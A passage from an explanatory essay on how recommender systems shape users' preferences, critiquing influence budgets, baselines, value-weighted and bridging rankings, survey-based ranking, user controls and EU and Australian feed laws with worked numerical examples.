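Constrained real-time reward forbids all influence, even influence that Bob would welcome. In most of the paper's examples, the only policy it allows is doing nothing. ParetoUD, short for Pareto efficiency with "unambiguous desirability", allows a change if every possible self finds the policy at least as good as doing nothing, which resembles requiring approval both before and after the change. Suppose the rock fan scores keeping her all-rock playlist at 10 and switching to a mixed one at 9, while her future jazz-loving self would score them at 5 and 20. ParetoUD rejects the switch because her present self would lose one point, even though her future self would gain 15. It would allow the switch if her present self scored both playlists at 10.

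No formula that uses only the scores can fix this, as an example from Carroll and colleagues shows. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer could nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges now, but she will once she is energised. Her four scores are the same as Bob's, so a system that uses only the scores must either get Diana to exercise and make Bob a conspiracy theorist, or do neither.

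The jazz listener and the political reader could also have identical scores. Their cases differ in how the preference came about and how it affected their lives, but the scores include neither. Designers could add these facts to the description of the problem, though Carroll and colleagues doubt that they could include everything relevant. The framework also scores actions rather than the change from one self to another, so it can't directly represent a meta-preference such as "I don't mind coming to like jazz, provided nobody tricks me into it".

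The examples are deliberately simple. They show that each notion can fail, but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people help each other in acceptable ways without a complete theory of changing selves.

### A limit on influence, and who picks the baseline

Instead of choosing whose scores count, a designer could limit how much the system changes people. In *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran compare a person's expected preferences under the system's policy, π, with their expected preferences under a baseline policy, π₀:

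Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

Here θₜ is the person's preferences at time t, E is the expected value and d is a measure of distance. The system must then keep within two limits:

Σ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every t

B is a budget for the total and δ is a cap at any one time.

Suppose jazz would stay at 5% of a listener's taste under the baseline, but a new recommender raises it to 10%, 15% and 20% over three months. The gaps of 5, 10 and 15 points add up to 30. If B is 40 and δ is 20, the recommender is within both limits. But if her taste then stays at 20%, the fourth month adds another 15 points and takes the total to 45. The recommender has now exceeded the budget B without changing her taste any further, so this budget penalises even a modest change if it lasts long enough.

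*Constructive Alignment* describes the cap as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula limits the distance from the baseline. The recommender could raise jazz from 5% to 25% in one month and still meet a cap of 20 points. To limit speed, the cap would have to apply to how much preferences change each month.

The formula can also miss polarisation, because it compares expected preferences. If a feed is equally likely to move a moderate reader 30 points to the left or 30 points to the right, her expected position stays the same and Δ is zero. Comparing the whole range of possible outcomes would reveal the change. These faults can be fixed, and Kanwal and Tran present their formulas as a starting point.

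A distance doesn't measure whether a change is good, and this problem is harder to repair. A 15-point move towards jazz counts the same as a 15-point move towards gambling. The paper therefore adds other conditions, such as that the system must not make people's factual beliefs less accurate or lead them to preferences they will later reject. The first condition could protect the political reader if the articles were false, but the second wouldn't, because she approves of her new preferences.

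The limits also depend heavily on the baseline. Suppose that with a new recommender, the gambler's interest in betting would reach 55 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the cap is 10 points.

| Baseline | His interest under it | Gap | Within the cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No app | 5 | 50 | No |
| Games chosen at random | 30 | 25 | No |
| The company's current recommender | 50 | 5 | Yes |

A company that used its current recommender as the baseline could also update the baseline with every release. Ten releases that each added five points would raise a user's interest by 50 points without exceeding the cap.

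Using a world without the system as the baseline avoids this but can count helpful influence against a system. The worker might have given up on nursing without the jobs site, because she had never met anyone like her who had become a nurse. A site that revived her ambition would then use up its influence budget, while one that left her resigned would use none. An app that helped an established gambler quit would also use up its budget. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline isn't enough where people's existing path involves addiction, discrimination or violence.

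The baseline for judging a change of preference can sensibly depend on the context. Minimal intervention may suit some systems, while an educational system might be compared with a human tutor. But this flexibility gives a lot of power to whoever chooses the baseline. Listeners could reasonably set their own limits for music. For gambling, the choice should belong to someone who doesn't profit from the bets. Political news is the hardest case, because a regulator who set the baseline would be deciding how far citizens' opinions may move, and a government could abuse that power. Publishing results against several baselines would at least show how much the verdict depends on the choice.

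### The reply that no life is free of influence

A defender of recommenders can reply that parents, friends, teachers and radio presenters also shape people's tastes, and that someone whom nobody had ever influenced would hardly have any. Colburn agrees that autonomy can't require the absence of influence. Kanwal and Tran say that influence on preferences is "neither bad nor avoidable". They point out that schools deliberately teach fairness and self-control, and that health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking.

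The reply is a good answer to anyone who objects to influence as such. A music service hasn't done anything wrong merely because a listener now loves jazz. It couldn't have avoided influencing her, since playing only rock would also have affected her taste. It would also be unfair to require a recommender to get the kind of advance approval we would never demand from a friend who lends someone a record.

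Some influence on users is unavoidable, but that doesn't justify any particular influence. The games app had to show the man something, but it didn't have to send him a free spin after midnight. The jobs site had to put some courses first, and it could have kept nursing among them. Operators can't escape responsibility by saying they would rather have no influence, and they still have to defend the kind they choose.

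The comparison between recommenders and friends also has limits. A friend who loves jazz doesn't usually earn money each time someone listens, record when the listener is tired, or test thousands of approaches on other people first. Friends also disagree with one another, so their influences tend to offset each other, whereas a single recommender may choose most of what someone hears or reads. A radio presenter also reaches many people, but they all hear the same programme and can discuss it. If a feed shows everyone different articles, a reader and her friends can't easily tell what it has left out.

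Schools and health campaigns also deliberately influence large numbers of people. Their influence can be bad, and some schools have taught children to despise their neighbours. But publicly run schools and campaigns generally state their aims openly, and voters can object to them and vote out the people responsible. A platform that wants the same latitude should be equally open about which preferences it encourages.

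## Ways to put other values into a ranking

To make a feed serve another value, somebody has to change the outcomes it predicts, the weights, who sets the weights, or whether it personalises the ranking at all. Disclosing what a ranking encourages, as X did when it published its weights, doesn't by itself change the ranking. Penalising preference shifts or capping a system's influence would limit how much it changes people, but a feed could stay within the limit and still be full of quarrels.

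| Remedy | What it changes | Value it embeds | Who chooses the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-weighted feed | What the score measures, and who sets the weights | Whichever values the user turns up | Users, from a list that researchers wrote |
| Bridging | How the software combines different people's approval | Agreement across a divide | The operator, by choosing bridging and the groups to bridge |
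| Survey-based ranking | The outcome predicted | Satisfaction, as users report it | The operator, who writes the question and sets its weight |
| Written instructions | What the software assumes about the user | Interests the user has stated | Users, within the operator's limits |
| A feed without personal ranking | Whether the software ranks for each person | Control over one's feed, and sometimes privacy | Legislators require the option and users decide whether to take it |

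### A feed ranked by nineteen values

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) rank posts by the values they express instead of the reactions they are likely to get. Their method uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges 19 basic values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as caring and equality, tend to be compatible, while those on opposite sides, such as caring and achievement, often conflict.

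A language model, GPT-4o, reads each post and labels it for every value, from 0 if the post doesn't support the value to 6 if it expresses it strongly. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1. The software then adds up the results:

Score = Σ weight × label

This is a weighted sum like X's, but the labels describe the post itself, so the score doesn't depend on how anyone will respond to it.

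Suppose Wei and Saanvi have the same two posts in their feeds. In post A, a neighbour has run a marathon to raise money for a hospice. In post B, an old classmate announces a promotion and a new car. The labels and weights are invented for this example, and both users leave the other 16 values at zero.

| Value | Label for A | Label for B | Wei's weight | Saanvi's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
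| Achievement | 3 | 6 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| Wealth | 0 | 4 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| **Wei's score** | **4.25** | **−2.5** | | |
| **Saanvi's score** | **4.75** | **6** | | |

Wei sees the marathon first and Saanvi sees the promotion first. If Saanvi lowers her weight on wealth from 0.25 to −0.25, the promotion drops to 4 and the marathon comes first for her too.

A post saying the 8:15 bus is cancelled expresses none of these values, so it scores 0. Saanvi would see it below the other two posts, even if she were waiting for the bus. Posts that contradict a value also get a 0 for it. A post abusing immigrants would get the same 0 for tolerance as the bus notice, so turning tolerance up to 1 wouldn't move it below the notice.

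The language model judges posts about as well as a person does. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared its labels with people's labels for 4,562 posts. On average, the model was 0.95 points away from the human average on a scale from 0 to 6, while individual people were 1.07 points away from the average of the others. An error of about one point is still large on that scale, and it arises partly because people disagree about what a post expresses.

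In the first of two experiments, 141 American users of X filled in a questionnaire about their values, and a browser extension collected posts from their For You feeds. In each of four rounds, participants saw two unlabelled feeds of 20 posts. X had ranked one, and the researchers had ranked the other by a single value that the participant held strongly. Participants correctly identified which feed contained more of that value 76.1% of the time. Fifty-two were right in all four rounds, compared with about nine expected from guessing. Participants recognised caring 90% of the time but respect, which the researchers defined as not upsetting or harming people, only 47% of the time.

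In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Depending on their group, they could move between one and five sliders or all 19. They then tried to tell their own feed from X's, and succeeded 63.4% of the time. Those who had moved one slider were right in 72.6% of rounds, compared with 61.5% for those who had moved more. If people guessed whenever they couldn't tell, those who had moved more than one slider could tell the feeds apart in only about 23% of rounds. The drop might be smaller than it looks, because the researchers' planned analysis found no significant trend as people moved more sliders, and they compared one slider with several only afterwards.

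The slider settings partly matched participants' questionnaire answers, with an average correlation of 0.39 among the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders. The new feeds contained many more posts about other people's welfare, while X's feeds had most strongly expressed pleasure and novelty. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.06, which means they put about 53% of pairs of posts in the same order. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues go too far in taking this as a sign that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see, because X had already selected every post in the comparison. X could be good at picking a few hundred suitable posts out of thousands and still put them in an order unrelated to the user's values.

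Both experiments tested whether people could recognise a feed ranked by their values. This was worth testing first, because a control that makes no visible difference would be useless. But each person took part in only one session, so the experiments can't show whether anyone would keep using such a feed or be better off with it. All the participants lived in the United States.

Users can only ask for values that are on the list. None of Schwartz's 19 values concerns whether a post is true, so users cannot ask for more accurate posts. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* offers a longer list that includes accuracy and privacy, and anyone building such a feed would have to choose between the lists before users could adjust it. More sliders would make the tool harder to use, and some participants already found 19 overwhelming.

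People could also use the sliders to shut out values they dislike. As a remedy, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far a user's settings can depart from those of the population. This would keep some opposing views in everyone's feed, but it would also impose majority values on minorities. The limit would hardly affect someone with average tastes, but if most people want little religious content, a devout member of a small faith might reach it long before the feed suited her.

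### Approval from both sides

Bridging-based ranking tries to reduce division more directly, by favouring items that people on both sides of a divide approve of. X uses it to decide which Community Notes, short corrections written by users, appear under posts. In its basic form, the software explains each person's rating of a note like this:

Rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint

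The software estimates raters' viewpoints from their ratings, without anyone labeling them as left-wing or right-wing. It does this by finding the pattern that best predicts who disagrees with whom. A note appears if its helpfulness is high enough after the software accounts for viewpoint.

Suppose 90 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and ten have a viewpoint of −1, and ignore the first two terms. Approval counts as a rating of 1 and rejection as 0. All 90 approve of note A, and all ten reject it. The formula fits these ratings if A has a helpfulness of 0.5 and a viewpoint of 0.5, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Note B has the approval of 72 of the 90 and eight of the ten, which is 80% of each group, so its viewpoint is 0 and its helpfulness is 0.8. B therefore ranks above A, although A has 90% approval overall and B has 80%.

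There is less evidence about using bridging to rank a whole feed. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested one such ranking and found no statistically significant effect on polarisation from that ranking alone. Only some of the participants received it, however, so the trial could easily have missed a small benefit.

Bridging makes more sense for corrections than for feeds. If people who usually disagree both find a correction helpful, that is some evidence that it is accurate and fair. Their agreement is much weaker evidence that a post deserves attention. People who disagree about politics can still all like pictures of kittens, so a feed ranked purely by shared approval could be pleasant but uninformative. An operator could avoid this by comparing only posts on the same subject.

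The method can also hide a just complaint. In the United States of the 1830s, a ranking that required approval from both slaveholders and their opponents would have hidden the case for abolition. Posts that matter to small groups outside the main divide can also rank low, even though nobody objects to them. For example, a post about sign-language interpreters may matter a great deal to deaf users but draw little response from either side.

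Bridging is harder to game than a count of likes, because a party can't get its own notes approved just by having more supporters rate them. But its supporters could rate other notes the way their opponents would until the software classified them as opponents, and then rate the party's notes highly. This takes patience, but an organised campaign could do it.

### Ranking by predicted survey answers

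Survey-based ranking works like ordinary ranking, except that it predicts how each user would answer a survey question. YouTube described such a system in 2021. The company asked viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted watch time as valuable only for videos they gave four or five stars.

The Facebook Reels test is good evidence that adding survey predictions to a ranking can work on a real platform, at least when satisfaction and engagement rise together. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues note that engagement often dominates a platform's final decision about what to launch. If a survey prediction has a small weight and the ranking formula must also pass an engagement test, the prediction may change the ranking only where satisfaction and engagement already agree.

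Choosing the question's wording is also a value judgment. The question on Reels is how well a video matches the viewer's interests. A gambler could truthfully answer that a slot machine video matches his interests perfectly, but answer very differently if asked whether he was glad to have seen it.

The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. Suppose 10,000 people watch each of two videos:

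| | Comedy clip | Documentary |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied viewers | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| Share of satisfied viewers who answer | 3% | 2% |
| Share of dissatisfied viewers who answer | 1% | 2% |
| Answers from satisfied viewers | 150 | 120 |
| Answers from dissatisfied viewers | 50 | 80 |
| Satisfaction according to the survey | 75% | 60% |

The documentary satisfied more people, but a model trained on these answers would favour the comedy clip. An operator can correct for this if it knows how willingness to answer varies, which it can learn, for instance, by paying a random sample of viewers to rate everything they watch.

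Surveying users later may help identify videos that people enjoy now and regret afterwards. But a user who is pleased with the past month may have seen thousands of posts, so it's hard to tell which ones made the difference. Operators are therefore tempted to treat return visits as a sign of long-term satisfaction, even though these are another measure of use. Later surveys also miss everyone who has stopped using the service, and they count the approval of people whose preferences the feed has changed.

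The Twitter audit found that ranking posts by what users say they want can also show them fewer posts from political opponents. An operator that wants both satisfied users and a public that hears both sides would need something besides a satisfaction survey, such as a ranking bonus for civil posts from the other side.

### When an instruction conflicts with later behaviour

Written instructions let people state what they want, whereas surveys leave the software to predict it for most people. Instagram brought its topic controls to the main feed in June 2026, but Bell (2026) notes in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* that users could not ask for more posts from accounts they follow. According to Trattner, when people write a request to Facebook's chatbot, their recommendations can change within the same session. Threads, another Meta service, lets people address its algorithm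 in a public post.

These tools make it easier to express a mixed request, such as keeping the local newspaper but seeing fewer disaster videos. But Meta combines these instructions with the signals it already uses, including what the user does next. Trattner asks what should happen when a user's instructions and behavior conflict.

Suppose disaster videos have a score of 0.6 for a user named Ana, and stories from her local paper have 0.4. She asks for fewer disaster videos, and the software lowers their score to 0.3. If each disaster video she then watches adds 0.05, three of them raise the score to 0.45, and disaster videos rank first again even though she hasn't withdrawn her request. (The numbers are invented, since Meta has not published how it weighs an instruction.) Ana might have watched those three because a flood was threatening her sister's town.

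In Kleinberg's terms, the instruction probably comes from the reflective self and some of the viewing from the impulsive one, which is a good reason to give the instruction priority. But people change their minds and forget to update their settings. If Ana trains as a paramedic two years later, she may want the videos back and have forgotten why they disappeared.

Trattner distinguishes between kinds of request. If a user pauses or removes a topic, the instruction should hold for its stated period unless the user changes it. A softer request to "show less" can adapt to later behaviour, if the user knows it will. He also wants users to be able to suspend one interest without losing the rest of their profile, and to know what will replace it. Instagram's full reset is less precise, and because the software immediately starts learning from behaviour again, it may rebuild the interest the user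 wanted to lose.

His proposal handles Ana's case well. She could pause disaster videos for six months, and the app could ask whether to renew the pause when it ended. If her behaviour conflicted with her request, for example if she watched three disaster videos in a week, the app could ask whether the request still stood instead of deciding for her. Too many questions would be annoying, though, and the software would still have to classify what counts as a disaster video, so it might hide a local paper's report about flood defences by mistake.

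There is little evidence yet about whether the new controls work. Trattner suggests checking whether an excluded topic returns early and whether "show less" makes a topic appear less often than it otherwise would. These tests would show whether a control works as described, but not whether it improves anyone's mental health or reduces polarisation.

The main weakness of user controls is that many people never touch them, so a value offered only through settings does little for those people. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* lists the need for controls that people will use among the field's open problems. In the 2026 YouGov poll, 46% of Americans said they preferred chronological feeds, but only 24% of participants in the 2023 experiment on X had been using one, though all of them could. The two groups aren't directly comparable, and X users may like its algorithm more than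 other Americans would.

### Laws that require another feed

Legislators can regulate how platforms explain their rankings and what alternatives they offer more easily than they can set the weight a ranking gives to a comment. The European Union's Digital Services Act, now in force, requires both explanations and alternatives. Under Article 27, as Trattner summarises it, platforms must set out the main parameters of their recommenders and how users can influence them. If a platform offers several ways of ordering content, users must have direct access to the setting for choosing between them. Article 38 applies only to very large platforms and search engines, defined in the Act as those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, the automated use of personal data to assess someone's interests or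 behaviour.

The alternative feed doesn't have to be chronological. A list of a country's most popular videos could qualify, because everyone would see the same list. Such a feed protects privacy but may be less useful and less varied, as popularity-based recommendations were in Schnidman's model of the music market. The Act also doesn't require platforms to publish their weights or offer a full reset. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors recommend permanent resets and feedback with lasting effects, but they are voluntary. The Digital Fairness Act, still in preparation, may address unfair personalisation.

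Australia has gone further by regulating which feed people see when they open an app. Its parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care law on 25 November 2026. *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* (Stan, 2026) reports that the law takes effect in a year. Under the September draft, the *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (Parliament of Australia, 2026), that year begins when the bill receives royal assent. Platforms therefore don't have to offer the choice yet, and the communications minister can still make rules about which services the law covers and how the controls must work.

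The Australian government's plan, set out in the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026), requires platforms to notify new and existing users and let them choose their default feed. Users can choose personalised recommendations or "the friends and creators they choose to follow". News reports often described the plan as a move to chronological feeds, but GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) points out that the second option determines whose posts appear but not their order. Unless the detailed rules forbid it, a platform could still rank posts from followed accounts by predicted engagement, which might keep a quarrel between two of the user's friends at the top.

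Many apps already have a tab for followed accounts but return to recommendations at the next visit, so users have to choose again each time. The Australian plan addresses the resulting low take-up by requiring platforms to ask people once which feed they want and then respect the answer. Pearlman (2026), in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*, reports that most of the experts consulted preferred a default without algorithmic content, so that people would get recommendations only by asking for them. The plan's effect will depend heavily on which feed people get if they close the notice without choosing.

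Meta and other platforms argue that people don't really want feeds without an algorithm, because users say they prefer them but engagement always falls when they get one. Hutchinson (2026), who reports this argument in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, replies that spending less time scrolling may be good for people. A fall in engagement alone can't show which feed serves people better. But with a feed of followed accounts, new users who follow nobody would have nothing to read, and small creators would find it harder to reach strangers.

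The political objection is about who holds power. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that the plan gives control to people, not the government. In the Liberal Party's *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form*, the opposition replied that the draft left too much power with the communications minister and threatened lawful speech. This objection applies mainly to the wider duty to prevent harm, which carries penalties of up to A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. A cautious company might remove legal posts to avoid such a fine. The objection applies less to the choice of feed, which doesn't require platforms to remove anything and lets users keep recommendations if they like them.

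In earlier experiments, switching existing users to chronological feeds didn't detectably change their political opinions. The Australian choice may not either, since accounts the algorithm introduced people to would also fill the new feed. The choice may have more effect on new users. Switching X's algorithm on did change opinions, and someone who starts with a feed of accounts they chose might avoid that change, although nobody has yet tested this with people new to a platform.
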